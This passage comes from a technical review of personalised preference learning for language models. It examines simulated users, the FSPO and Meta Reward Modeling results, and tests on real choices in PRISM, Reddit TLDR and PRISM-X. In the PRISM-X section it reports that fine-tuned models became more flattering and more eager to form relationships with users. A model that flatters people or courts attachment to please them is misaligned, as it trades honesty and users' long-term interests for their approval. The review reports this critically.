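With the Llama model, the new method reached 74.5%, 64.6% and 62.5%, again the best result on each dataset. To check whether this accuracy depended on the labels, the researchers replaced the update with one designed for predicting the next word. Accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.1%, the level of guessing. Once the model has updated its fast weights, the history can be left out of its input. Putting it back changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Scoring without the history was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as reading it each time.

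Some of the competing methods did much worse in this comparison than in their own papers. Variational preference learning reached 74.8% on UF-P-2 in Poddar and colleagues' experiments, but 50.2% here. A weaker language model probably didn't cause the drop, since the original result used the older GPT-2. The encoder may have left z at the prior, as in the example with two camps. Until someone explains the difference, the table is stronger evidence that the new method works than that the other methods fail.

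The results also provide little evidence about unseen users. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 have the same simulated users in training and testing. For PersonalLLM, half of the test comparisons came from 20 unseen users and half from the 100 raters, but the accuracy combines both groups.

### Would larger models use the labels?

Both language models in the label-swapping test are very small by current standards, and nobody seems to have published the same test with larger ones. A larger model may be better at connecting each label with the right answer in a long input, but related experiments have not settled whether this is true.

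The closest study is *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, which also uses synthetic preferences. Any candidate answer can be the preferred one, depending on the feedback in the history, so a model can't do well by ignoring the feedback. Language models without special training struggled, while fine-tuned models with seven to eight billion parameters did better. This suggests that models of that size can learn to use a history, but it doesn't show how often swapping the labels would reverse their predictions.

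Larger models also did better in Li and colleagues' writing experiments. With one sample from each author and no special training, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters identified the right news article 77.6%, 82.3% and 86.4% of the time. However, writing samples aren't labeled as chosen or rejected, so these models didn't have to track labels.

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* compares texts generated for particular users with the texts those users wrote. For language models with at least three billion parameters, putting examples in the prompt worked better than every method that used a reward model to steer the writing. At seven billion parameters, the advantage was about three points on a measure of shared words. Here too, a model could have copied the style and vocabulary of the examples without using the labels.

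Researchers could repeat the test with a larger model without collecting new answers. The results would be harder to interpret with real users, because no rule determines what a real person would prefer if her earlier choices had been the opposite. Wang, Zhao and colleagues could check each swap against the rules that defined their simulated users.

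## Can simulated users replace real ones in training?

Researchers use simulated users for training as well as testing. Multi-user pretraining needs many raters with several comparisons each, but few datasets of real people's choices have both. PRISM has many people but few choices from each, while the Reddit summaries have many choices from few people. Larger datasets usually don't record who made each choice. Singh and colleagues write that no large public dataset of real users' preferences is good enough for developing personalised assistants, so they simulate the raters.

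The bound that Barreto and colleagues proved depends heavily on the number of raters. With a variance between raters of 0.01, as in the earlier example, and unlimited comparisons from each rater, the bound is 0.64 for four raters and 0.008 for 1,500. The penalty lies between 0 and 1, so the bound for four raters guarantees almost nothing. Simulation makes it easy to have 1,500 raters. But the bound assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve, whereas simulated raters come from a population their designers invented.

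### Users made from scores and reward models

One way to make a simulated user is to reuse quality scores. UltraFeedback contains answers that GPT-4 rated on several criteria. For the UltraFeedback-P (UF-P) datasets, Poddar and colleagues turned each criterion into a user who always picks the answer with the higher score on it. UF-P-2 has users for helpfulness and honesty, and UF-P-4 adds users for instruction-following and truthfulness.

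The simulated users in UF-P-4 differ only in which good quality they put first. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, regard all four criteria as universal values, so they left UF-P-4 out of a test that reverses users' preferences. In the paper's 2025 preprint, every preference they list for UF-P-4 is for more of a quality. Real people also disagree about humour or length, where neither preference is better. A model trained on four users can learn to recognise each of them, but it gets almost no evidence about how a fifth might differ.

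PersonalLLM uses reward models instead of criteria, so it can produce any number of users by weighting the same ten models' scores differently for each one. Suppose two users give weight to only two of the models, one of which scores response A 2 points higher than response B, while the other scores B 1 point higher. A user who weights the two models equally prefers A by 0.5 points, while a user who gives the first a weight of 0.2 and the second 0.8 prefers B by 0.4.

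However, if all ten reward models score A higher, every simulated user will prefer A. The models were trained on pooled preferences, so all ten may lack a taste that is rare among people, and then no simulated user made by mixing them can have it.

Researchers who use PersonalLLM also decide how much its users disagree, through the weights they draw and the pairs of answers they select. In the experiments described earlier, a population model predicted 93.1% of choices in the more uniform setting of Bose and colleagues, but only 48.8% in the tests of Wang, Zhao and colleagues. The benefit of personalisation depends on the amount of disagreement, which researchers have to measure when the users are real people.

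### Users assembled from forum replies

Li, Guan and colleagues tried to get closer to real behaviour with AlignX, a dataset of over 1.3 million examples, about 1.2 million of them from Reddit. For each post with several replies, a language model rates every reply on 90 dimensions, including personality traits such as agreeableness, needs such as order or autonomy, and interests such as pets or travel. An algorithm then sorts the replies into three groups by how similar their ratings are, picks two groups at random, and draws one reply from each. One becomes the reply the user prefers, and the other the reply she rejects.

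The procedure gives the user a history only after this. It searches other posts for 16 replies that resemble the preferred one on the 90 dimensions and treats them as the user's own writing. It also searches those posts for 16 pairs that resemble the chosen pair and treats them as the user's own choices. A language model also reads the two replies and describes a person who would prefer the first.

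Real people wrote the replies, but none of them made any of these choices. Li, Guan and colleagues describe the histories as a distillation of a user's past interactions, but their algorithm doesn't track individuals across posts, so the 16 replies in a history may come from 16 different people.

This leaves out most of what multi-user pretraining is supposed to teach. If people who joke about parenting also tend to want detailed travel advice, a model can't learn this from AlignX, because two replies enter the same history only if a language model rates them as similar. AlignX also contains no majority taste, since which of the two replies the user prefers is random.

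Li, Guan and colleagues trained two versions of a language model on AlignX. One reads the history directly, and the other first converts it into a list of preferences on the 90 dimensions. They counted how often each version favoured the preferred reply more strongly than an untrained reference model did. A model can succeed on this measure while still ranking the rejected reply higher, so it isn't pairwise accuracy. With 16 replies or 16 comparisons as the history, both versions succeeded in 58% to 60% of cases. With the written description, they succeeded in 88% and 91%, but the model that wrote the description had been shown which reply was preferred.

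Training on AlignX did teach the models to use the choices in a history. When the researchers reversed those choices, the two versions reversed 37% and 51% of their predictions, compared with 3% to 8% for ordinary models of similar size. But the training helped little with preferences about humour and pragmatism. After fine-tuning on 6,355 further simulated examples about these, models that had trained on AlignX succeeded in about 54% of cases, and an ordinary language model in 52%. The researchers call both dimensions new, although their list of 90 already includes humour as an interest.

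More simulated data didn't reliably help with real people either. On comparisons from PRISM, the version that reads the history directly succeeded in 76.7% of cases after training on 7% of AlignX, but 68.2% after training on all of it. The other version improved from 52.4% to 55.9%.

### Giving personas varied and consistent tastes

Singh and colleagues build each user from a written description, called a persona, and use a language model to simulate that person's choices. For Roleplay, the most general of their three domains, they combine age groups, regions and genders and generate 30 personas for each combination, or 1,500 in all. Some questions could come from anyone, while others suit one group, such as questions about retirement for older people.

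They argue that such data must be diverse and consistent. Diverse data needs answers that people could disagree about, which a single language model rarely produces. Ten answers to the same question from Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical, even with a setting that makes the output more random. The researchers therefore first ask for different points of view. For a question about learning to cook, these might be watching videos, using a recipe book or taking a class. A model then writes an answer from each. When several models wrote the answers, the average similarity fell to 0.71.

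Consistency is harder because a short description leaves most choices open. For example, one persona is a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals. This doesn't indicate whether she would rather start a career in digital marketing by freelancing for small businesses or by building her own website. In such cases, GPT-4o picks an answer at random and adds a sentence to the description justifying it. Here it added that she prefers hands-on experiences and connecting with local communities. After many such additions, a language model uses the finished description to label all of that persona's comparisons.

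To measure the effect of refining the personas, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o make the same choice for a persona ten times and calculated the entropy of the answers. The entropy is 0 if all ten agree and 0.69 nats (1 bit) if they split evenly. Refinement lowered the average from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, the entropy of a user who makes the same choice about 97% of the time.

The starting entropy may have been about what random answers would produce. Ten fair coin tosses often split unevenly, so their measured entropy averages 0.64 nats rather than the 0.69 of an even split. If the researchers calculated entropy separately for each set of ten answers, the original descriptions gave GPT-4o almost no basis for choosing.

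Real people are less consistent than the refined personas. Someone who favours an option by a gap of 1 picks it 73% of the time, an entropy of 0.58 nats. A model trained on more consistent users may give too much weight to a single answer. Suppose users belong to two equal camps. If they follow their camp 97% of the time, one answer makes it 94% likely that the next will favour the same camp. If they follow it 73% of the time, that probability is 61%.

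Singh and colleagues argue that the random additions keep the personas from being stereotypes, since any pattern of choices can arise. But the additions also leave many of a persona's traits unrelated to each other. A model trained on real raters can learn that people who choose the museum also tend to choose the Riviera Maya, whereas personas contain that link only if a language model associates the two.

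The researchers also controlled how much the personas differed. They compared the personas' choices and regenerated data when the personas disagreed too much, because a model can't transfer what it learns from one user to another if the two have nothing in common.

### Does the simulated population have to be accurate?

Singh and colleagues borrow an idea from robotics called domain randomisation. Engineers train a robot in many simulations with different physical properties, hoping that the real world's properties will fall within that range. Similarly, a real user might fall between the personas, even if none closely resembles her.

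The shrinkage example gives some support to this idea. There, the variance between real users was 1, and the noise variance of each answer was 4. With the correct prior, the expected squared error after 12 answers was 0.25, compared with 0.33 without a prior. If the simulated users vary four times as much as real people, the error is 0.29, still better than with no prior. If they vary only a quarter as much, it is 0.39, because the model gives too little weight to the user's own answers. Simulating too much variety is therefore safer than simulating too little.

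This calculation assumes that the simulated average is right and that real people differ in the same ways as the personas. If personas differ in their hobbies but real users mostly differ in how much detail they want, making the hobbies more varied won't help.

Singh and colleagues call diversity and consistency crucial for transfer to real users. Their measurements show that varying the viewpoints and refining the personas changed the data as intended. But they don't report results for models trained without these steps, so their results don't show how much either step helps real users.

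### Training on a million simulated choices

The three domains together contain 1.38 million comparisons, of which about 994,000 are for training and development. FSPO, short for few-shot preference optimisation, uses them to train Llama 3.2 3B to infer a user's preferences from a few of her comparisons, H, in its input. The quantity to minimise is the average over users, and over each user's other comparisons, of

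(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log [M(a⁺ | x, H) / π(a⁺ | x)] − log [M(a⁻ | x, H) / π(a⁻ | x)]

a⁺ is the answer she preferred and a⁻ is the one she rejected. As in the Preference Pretrained Transformer, M is the new model, π is the original model, and x is the question. So h measures how far the new model has shifted towards her preferred answer.

This loss is called IPO, and unlike direct preference optimisation, it has a target for h. With β = 0.5, the target is 1, which is reached when the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown about 2.7-fold. If both answers started at 25%, and the preferred one rose to 50% while the rejected one fell to 12.5%, h would be 1.39, and the loss would push the model back a little. Direct preference optimisation would keep rewarding a wider gap. This could matter for simulated users, because they almost never contradict themselves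 and so their choices do little to limit the gap. In practice, the two losses performed almost equally well.

Each time a user comes up again in training, the model receives a new set of that user's comparisons as input. This should make it harder for the model to memorise choices by recognising a particular history.

In a second version, the model first writes a description of the user, then answers given both the description and the user's comparisons. Training rewards descriptions that are closer to the true persona. In one example, the persona was a 53-year-old travel blogger in North America who likes spontaneous adventures and dark humour. The model described someone who values human connection, nature and personal growth over technology and wealth. The description recovers some of her values but would fit a great many people.

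### Results with simulated users

Singh and colleagues tested the Roleplay model on personas and questions that were absent from training. GPT-4o, given the true persona, judged whether the Roleplay model's answer suited that persona better than one from the original Llama model, which had no information about the user.

| System | What it had about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained with IPO on everyone's choices | Apparently nothing | 72.4% |
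| Llama, without further training | Her comparisons | 63.2% |
| Variational preference learning | Her comparisons | 67.3% |
| FSPO | Her comparisons | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description first | Her comparisons | 90.3% |
| Llama, without further training | Her true persona | 90.9% |

Writing a description of the user helped the model do almost as well as one that had the true persona. The last row shows that the original Llama could already write suitable answers when given a description, so the difficult part was inferring one from her choices.

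However, much of FSPO's lead over the original Llama may have little to do with individual users. The model in the first row learned from the same population but apparently didn't have the user's comparisons, since the paper describes IPO as a population-based method. It won 72.4% of the time. FSPO won 65.7% with one comparison in its input, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. So FSPO needed more than four comparisons from the user to beat the population model. Barreto and colleagues found a similar threshold for their reward-feature model.

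More training data mostly helped. The win rate was 70.1% with a tenth of each user's comparisons, 69.5% with a quarter, and 78.3% with half.

In another domain, the simulated users differed in education, from primary school to expert. The original Llama won 92.4% of the time just from having a user's comparisons in its input, and FSPO raised this to 97.8%. The differences between these users were probably obvious from the text, since an explanation for a child reads very differently from one for an expert.

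All of these figures come from experiments in which language models wrote the personas and answers, chose between the answers, and judged the results. Singh and colleagues also removed comparisons from both the training and test data if swapping the order of the two answers changed the choice. A high win rate therefore shows that FSPO learned different people's preferences as simulated by a language model, on questions where the simulated preference was clear.

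### What did fifty real people prefer?

In their human study, Singh and colleagues tested the Roleplay model on 50 people recruited online, evenly split across genders and continents. According to the instructions, participants chose between two answers to each of nine questions on one page and 11 on the next. The choices on the first page served as the adaptation examples. On the second page, one answer came from FSPO and the other from a baseline model, in random order. FSPO won 68.2% of the comparisons with the original Llama and 72.3% of those with a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the same dataset.

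To rule out some simple explanations for the result, the researchers had the original Llama write about 250 words per answer, roughly the length of FSPO's, in paragraphs without special formatting. They also matched the number of suggestions in the two answers, since people often prefer a direct answer to a list of possibilities. All the questions were about everyday recommendations, so the result doesn't extend to politics or values.

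The statistical test treats every judgement as independent, although each person made 11 of them. Someone who likes FSPO's style will probably choose it repeatedly, so the reported p-value of about 6 in a billion is too small. But this doesn't overturn the result. Even if each person's answers were so alike that they counted as a single vote, 68% would be 34 votes out of 50, assuming all 50 people compared FSPO with the original Llama. A result at least that high would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

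In an earlier version of the study by Singh and colleagues, 25 participants chose FSPO over the original Llama 71.2% of the time. If the 50 participants in the later version include those 25, the ones added chose FSPO about 65% of the time.

FSPO's win rate against Llama was about 14 points lower with real participants than with simulated users. Inconsistent choices could explain this gap even if FSPO judged real people's tastes equally well. If participants had the same preferences as the simulated users but chose against them 22% of the time, the win rate would fall from 82.6% to 68.2%. The two tests also differed in other ways, such as the judge.

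It is unclear whether people preferred FSPO's answers because they suited the individual or because they were better for almost everyone. Neither baseline separates these explanations, because the original Llama wasn't trained on the simulated preferences and the fine-tuned model imitated answers without learning which of two a user preferred. The population model trained with IPO would have been a better comparison, but the human study didn't include it. With simulated users, that model had a 72.4% win rate against the original Llama, which is higher than FSPO achieved with real people.

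A more direct control would be to give FSPO another participant's choices. If Maria prefers the answer based on her own choices to one based on Ahmed's, the choices must explain the difference, because the model and its training are the same. If she prefers each one to Llama's answer equally often, FSPO is just a better general assistant. Singh and colleagues report no such control. The study is good evidence that training on simulated preferences can produce answers that real people like, but weak evidence that the model learned much about any one of them from nine choices.

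Their result on the real people in PRISM addresses personalisation more directly, because they compared FSPO with a population model. FSPO reached 82.8% accuracy and the population model reached 61.7%. But the paper doesn't give the number of adaptation examples or explain how the researchers divided the data, so such a large gain is hard to interpret. They also appear to have trained FSPO on PRISM itself. If so, the result supports the method but doesn't show whether simulated raters can replace real ones.

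### How closely do simulated users match people?

Singh and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm, which simulates crowdworkers' feedback for about a fiftieth of the cost and agrees well with human judgements. This group-level agreement is useful for training a population model, but it doesn't show that a persona of a 53-year-old travel blogger chooses as any particular travel blogger would.

Li, Guan and colleagues had people check 500 of AlignX's written descriptions, which scored an average of 8.8 out of 10 for qualities such as consistency, safety and grounding in the text. This is evidence that the descriptions are plausible, but a plausible reading of two forum replies may not match any real person's tastes.

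A direct test would start with real people who have made many choices. Researchers would build a simulated counterpart of each person from a description or from some of her choices, then measure how often it makes the same choices she did in the remaining cases. People don't always make the same choice twice, so even a good counterpart won't match every one. If someone repeats her own choices 80% of the time, a counterpart that matches 75% of them is doing well.

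Even a high rate of agreement wouldn't be enough to make the counterparts good raters. If 75% of people prefer the same answer to each question, a simulator that always gives the majority's answer matches 75% of choices, but a model trained on it would learn that people never differ. Researchers would also have to check whether the counterparts disagree with each other as often as the real people do, and whether the same choices go together, such as the museum and the Riviera Maya.

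## How much does personalisation improve predictions for real people?

When researchers test on real people's choices, personalised models usually predict about as well as a population model. In a 2026 comparison on two datasets of such choices, the best method gained one to two percentage points, and most methods gained less than one. Gains with simulated users were often several times larger. Real people may have few individual tastes to learn, or the tests may give a model too little evidence to learn them.

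### Two collections of real choices

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) covers the wider range of people. Its 1,500 participants, recruited in late 2023, were born in 75 countries, and each held about six conversations with language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, but two conversations had to be about their values and two more about something controversial where they lived. On the first turn, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation and gave two answers at every later turn. Of any two answers to the same prompt, the one the participant rated higher counts as the one they prefer.

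Many of these comparisons are close. After the first turn, both answers come from the same model and tend to be alike, and Kirk and colleagues found that their ratings were closer together than those from the first turn. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, so about 70% of all turns come after the first. The researchers also acknowledge that rating on a slider takes more thought than picking a winner, which adds noise to each person's ratings. They instructed the models to write at most 50 words, so PRISM contains little evidence about who likes long answers.

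Reddit TLDR has fewer people but far more judgements from each. The researchers who collected it kept only raters who tended to agree with them, so these raters probably differ less from one another than ordinary readers do.

### Half a point on PRISM

*One Adapts to Any* compares Meta Reward Modeling with most of the methods described so far. The data came from 1,287 people in PRISM, after filtering, and 40 in Reddit TLDR. In each dataset, half the people served as raters and the other half as unseen users. The models learned from half of each person's data and predicted that person's choices in the other half. On Reddit, each rater supplied only 100 or 150 comparisons for training, and each unseen user supplied 50. The researchers repeated the experiments with 20 random divisions into raters and unseen users.

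The table gives pairwise accuracy, calculated for each person and then averaged over raters and unseen users together.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 comparisons per rater | Reddit, 150 comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1, without further training | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Skywork V2, without further training | 60.3% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Population model | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
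| Group Preference Optimization | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.3% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, examples in the prompt | 63.7% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.4% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling on Skywork V1 | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling on Skywork V2 | 65.3% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

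(PAL's 64.5% is probably a misprint, since its accuracy in that setting was 65.8% for raters and 65.9% for unseen users.)

Training on the dataset itself improved predictions much more than personalisation did. On PRISM, a general reward model was right about 60% of the time, and a population model trained on the preferences of PRISM's raters was four to five percentage points more accurate. Meta Reward Modeling was the only personalised method that did better than the population model.

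Even Meta Reward Modeling's lead is smaller than the last row suggests. These methods mostly start from numbers that an existing reward model computes for each answer. According to *One Adapts to Any*, most of the competing methods used numbers from Skywork V1, and the population model was probably one of them. If so, it should be compared with the version of Meta Reward Modeling that also used Skywork V1, which was only half a point better on PRISM. The other 0.4 points of the lead came from a newer reward model, not from learning about individuals. On Reddit, the lead with Skywork V1 was 1.0 points, and the newer reward model added 1.2.

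A difference of half a point is also close to what chance could produce. Each person's test half contains about three conversations, or ten turns, so there are roughly 13,000 test turns in all. If two models disagree on one comparison in ten, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Repeating the experiment with 20 random divisions doesn't remove this error, because every division uses the same 1,287 people.

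The models predicted the choices of raters and unseen users almost equally well, differing by at most 0.6 points for any method. On Reddit, the raters had supplied two or three times as many comparisons as the unseen users, but this made no visible difference. The models therefore seem to have learned little about individual tastes, even those of the raters.

These results also make FSPO's 82.8% on PRISM harder to explain. FSPO wasn't part of this comparison, but all the methods tested scored more than 17 points lower.

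### The same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study to test whether people prefer to talk to a model that has learned from their own choices.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. One version learned from everyone's PRISM ratings together. The other also learned a vector for each person, which comes before that person's prompt in the input. This vector is a weighted mixture of vectors shared by all participants, much as a reward-feature model gives each person their own weights on shared features. A third system had a written description of the participant in its prompt, and used a larger version of Llama for some participants. The fourth was the original Llama. Each participant talked to all four systems on each of four topics, without knowing which was which.

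People preferred both fine-tuned models to the original Llama and to the system with a written description, although the descriptions made that system process 38 times as many tokens. But the personal vectors brought only marginal gains over training on everyone's ratings. FSPO's human study lacked this comparison. The result suggests that most of the benefit came from learning what people like in general.

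The participants were PRISM raters, not unseen users, so the model already had all their PRISM ratings, about 46 per person. But their tastes may have changed in two years, and the models they rated in 2023 were much weaker than those they have used since. Either could have made the personal vectors less useful.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the shared model did so well partly because people with different tastes tend to ask different questions, so a model can adapt to a person just by adapting to the prompt. For example, someone who asks for help with a prayer has already revealed something about the answer they would like. This could also explain why the population model did well in the reward-model comparison, since PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts.

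Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering, more eager to form a relationship with the user, and wordier. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with these traits, but the researchers warn that the traits could be harmful in the long run. The traits appeared in the fine-tuned models generally, which is further evidence that training picked up shared tastes.

### How predictable is a person?

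A person's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. Personalisation can add at most the difference between this limit and the population model's accuracy. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call this difference the room for personalisation. To measure it, researchers need to know how often people make the same choice when asked again.

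Suppose someone picks her favourite from a pair with probability p. A perfect model of her is right with probability p, while two independent answers from her agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Let c be the share of all pairs on which her two answers agree. The highest possible accuracy then lies between

c and (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2

If someone repeats 80% of her choices when asked again, the ceiling on prediction accuracy for her is between 80% and 89%. It is 80% if she is certain about some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, and 89% if she is equally unsure about every pair.

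If 65% is the highest accuracy possible on PRISM, people would repeat only 55% to 65% of their choices when asked again. This is possible for close comparisons on a slider, but their ratings would then be not much more consistent than chance. If people repeat 80% of their choices, personalisation could in principle add 15 percentage points or more to the population model's accuracy.

Neither PRISM nor Reddit TLDR includes the repeated choices needed to measure how consistent people's choices are. Dong and colleagues suggest that consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, but this is a guess based on the reliability psychologists look for in surveys. They list the consistency of Reddit TLDR's raters as unknown.

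*PRISM-X* does measure how consistent people are with their own judgements. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of the 530 participants in the same experiment, using that person's profile. The simulated participants ranked the four systems roughly as the real ones did overall. But on individual judgements, they agreed with the real participants far less than those participants agreed with themselves. They also differed less from one another than the real people did, and the position of an answer on the screen influenced them more. People's choices therefore contain regularities that a capable language model doesn't capture from a profile. But some of these may be tastes that most people share, so this doesn't show how much a personalised model could gain.

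### Do the raters really disagree?

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement among the five raters who had judged the most Reddit summaries. On 49% of the pairs, at least one rater disagreed with the others, and on 27%, at least 30% of the raters went against the majority. But each of the five agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time.

People with identical preferences could produce these figures through mistakes alone. If five such people each picked the wrong summary 17% of the time, each would agree with the majority on 84% of pairs, in the middle of the reported range. (Part of this agreement is automatic, because a person's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would each agree with it 69% of the time.) So the raters may disagree mostly because they are inconsistent, and a personalised model can't learn anything from inconsistency.

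The results for different methods support this reading. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, and seven performed about equally well on the Reddit data. The eighth, which put the three most relevant earlier choices into a language model's prompt, performed close to chance. Even a separate reward model for each person, which can learn any taste given enough data, had no clear advantage over the population model. These raters had probably supplied thousands of comparisons each, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain this.

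Nobody can measure disagreement this way on PRISM, because participants wrote their own prompts and so almost never judged the same answers. Their survey responses show that they want different things, at least in principle. Nearly all wanted factual and helpful answers, but their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect their values averaged 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26. However, Kirk and colleagues found that what people said they wanted was only weakly related to how they later rated the models' answers on the same qualities. People may disagree about what an assistant should be like and still mostly choose the same answers.

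### Too few examples, too few raters or weak methods?

Having too few examples per user explains the PRISM results better than the Reddit results. An unseen user in PRISM supplies about ten turns of ratings, many of them on nearly identical answers. In *One Adapts to Any*, accuracy rose steadily for every method as unseen users supplied more examples, which suggests that ten turns are too few.

The models may also have had too few raters, or too little data from each, to learn how people differ. On Reddit, multi-user training used only 20 raters, and Barreto and colleagues' model kept improving with more than 20. On PRISM, multi-user training used over 600 raters, but each supplied only about ten turns. Both datasets are therefore weak tests of what multi-user pretraining could achieve with thousands of raters and many comparisons from each.

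Personalisation methods can work when users differ strongly and never contradict themselves. On the simulated users of PersonalLLM, Dong and colleagues found that Group Preference Optimization needed only 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user to approach the accuracy of a reward model trained on all of that user's data. On P-SOUPS, another set of simulated users, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. But Group Preference Optimization failed there, so a method that works on one set of users may fail on another.

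The features may also be a weak point, because most methods in the 2026 comparison took them from Skywork, which was trained on pooled preferences. Experiments with simulated users gave conflicting results on whether such features can describe individuals. The 2026 comparison doesn't settle this, because none of its methods learned features from scratch on labelled raters.

The most likely reason for the small gains on Reddit seems to be that people there have few lasting disagreements. On PRISM, the cause could be too few examples per person or noise in their judgements, and we can't tell which from the evidence. Asking a few hundred people to judge the same pairs twice, some weeks apart, would show how much of their behaviour is predictable.

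### The worst-served tenth

A model's average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy for some people. On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling on Skywork V1 predicted 64.9% of unseen users' choices on average, but only 37.9% for the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy. That is worse than guessing, and might seem to show that these people's tastes are opposite to everyone else's.

But the result could be mostly chance. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 65% for every user, and each user has ten test comparisons. Some users will happen to make several choices the model doesn't predict, and the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy would average about 37%, almost exactly what the researchers found.

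*One Adapts to Any* doesn't give the number of test comparisons per user, and the estimate of ten assumes one per turn. The first turn has up to four answers, which form six pairs. If the researchers used all of these, each user would have about 25 comparisons, and chance would put the worst tenth of users near 48%. But pairs from the same turn aren't independent. If a participant gives her top rating to the answer that the model scored lowest of four, the model gets three pairs wrong at once. This dependence would lower the 48% figure, as would users with fewer comparisons than average, so chance probably explains most of the gap even with 25 comparisons per user.

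Meta Reward Modeling gives extra weight to hard-to-predict raters to improve predictions for such users. This weighting raised accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9% for the worst-predicted tenth of unseen users, and by 0.4 points for all unseen users. Both gains are within about one standard deviation across the 20 divisions, and the gain for the worst-predicted tenth is too small to show that the weighting helps them in particular.

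Giving hard-to-predict raters more influence in training may help little on PRISM, because a rater can seem hard to predict by chance when she is judged on only a few choices. The main experiments trained on two raters at a time and gave more influence to the harder one, judged by her remaining nine or so turns. In a separate experiment with eight raters at a time, concentrating on the hardest tenth lowered overall accuracy and also made results worse for the worst-served users. This would be expected if most of the hard raters were hard only by chance.

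In the Reddit data, each person has nearly 1,900 test comparisons, so chance alone would put the worst tenth only about two points below average. *One Adapts to Any* reports sharp drops for the worst-served raters there too, so the drops probably reflect real differences. But these raters may make inconsistent choices rather than have unusual tastes, in which case a better model of their tastes wouldn't help.

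One of the eight simulated users that Dong and colleagues took from PersonalLLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The population model predicted this user's preferences badly, a separate reward model predicted them well, and a model with shared parameters and a personal vector was only partly successful. All five Reddit raters were closer to the majority, agreeing with it at least 81% of the time.

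Researchers could test whether PRISM has real minorities by splitting each user's test comparisons in half, finding the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy on one half, and measuring those users' accuracy on the other. If chance caused the low scores, their accuracy would return to about 65%.

### Does it matter whose parameters the model uses?

FSPO's human study also lacked a control in which the model receives another person's choices. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) ran a similar test with fitted parameters, on people who had written reviews on Amazon, Yelp or Google. PAL, LoRe, variational preference learning and several other methods learned a user's taste from comparisons built from up to eight of her earlier reviews. In each comparison, the text closer to what she had written counted as the better one. For each product or place, a language model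 then wrote 64 explanations of why it would suit the user, and each method picked one. The researchers scored the pick by its overlap with the user's own explanation, using ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

Giving each user another person's parameters or examples changed the score by at most 0.0008 for every trained method. The choice of method mattered far more. On the Amazon data, Group Preference Optimization scored 0.269, LoRe 0.250, and SynthesizeMe 0.196, which is barely better than a random pick. The trained methods apparently learned which texts resemble people's reviews in general.

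This result is limited evidence about personalisation on other tasks. The language model's prompt included a description of the user, so all 64 texts it wrote were already personalised. Ma and colleagues say this is why the swap made so little difference. The users also never chose between texts. A text can share many words with a user's review without being the one she would prefer to read, and eight reviews may contain more information about the products than about her taste.

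The same test would be more informative on PRISM and Reddit TLDR, where the labels come from people's own judgements. It would need no new data and would show how much of Meta Reward Modeling's small lead depends on having the right person's choices.

### A harder test with written needs

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make the user's needs matter more. It starts from 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle or society, each from a different person. Each question came with the person's earlier questions and a rubric of about five points that the person wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover these points and another to avoid them, and the reward model had to pick the one written to cover them.

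In the main test, the models had no information about the user, so their scores reflect general judgement. The best model was Gemini 3 Flash itself, which was right 72% to 76% of the time in the three subject areas. When Gemini had the rubric, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. Ma and colleagues interpret the difference of more than 20 points as room for personalisation. But the rubric decided which answer counted as better, so a nearly perfect score is to be expected. A model that has only the user's earlier questions may be unable to work out everything she wants in the next answer.

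General quality probably explains part of the 72% to 76%. Five annotators rated both answers in every pair, and the better answers averaged 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 4.3 to 4.6 for the others. Style also helped distinguish the answers. Simple classifiers that used only the frequency of words like "the" and "of", or measurements such as length and punctuation, reached 61% to 65%. The researchers conclude that style alone can't reliably separate the answers, but several reward models did no better than these classifiers.

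Personalised methods had no consistent advantage. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, adding a description of the user helped them in 12 of 15 cases, and variational preference learning with the description reached 70.5% on lifestyle questions. But a plain reward model based on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 69% to 71% without the description, and no personalised method built on that model beat it. Each person had only one question and no past choices, so the researchers had to adapt the methods to work from descriptions. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can infer someone's needs from their earlier questions rather than from pairwise comparisons.

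A person's earlier questions seem to contain useful information. General reward models were less accurate with the questions in their prompts. But when a separate model first used the questions to predict the rubric, accuracy recovered and was often higher than without any history. The people who asked the questions did not judge the answers, though, so this doesn't show which answers they would have chosen.

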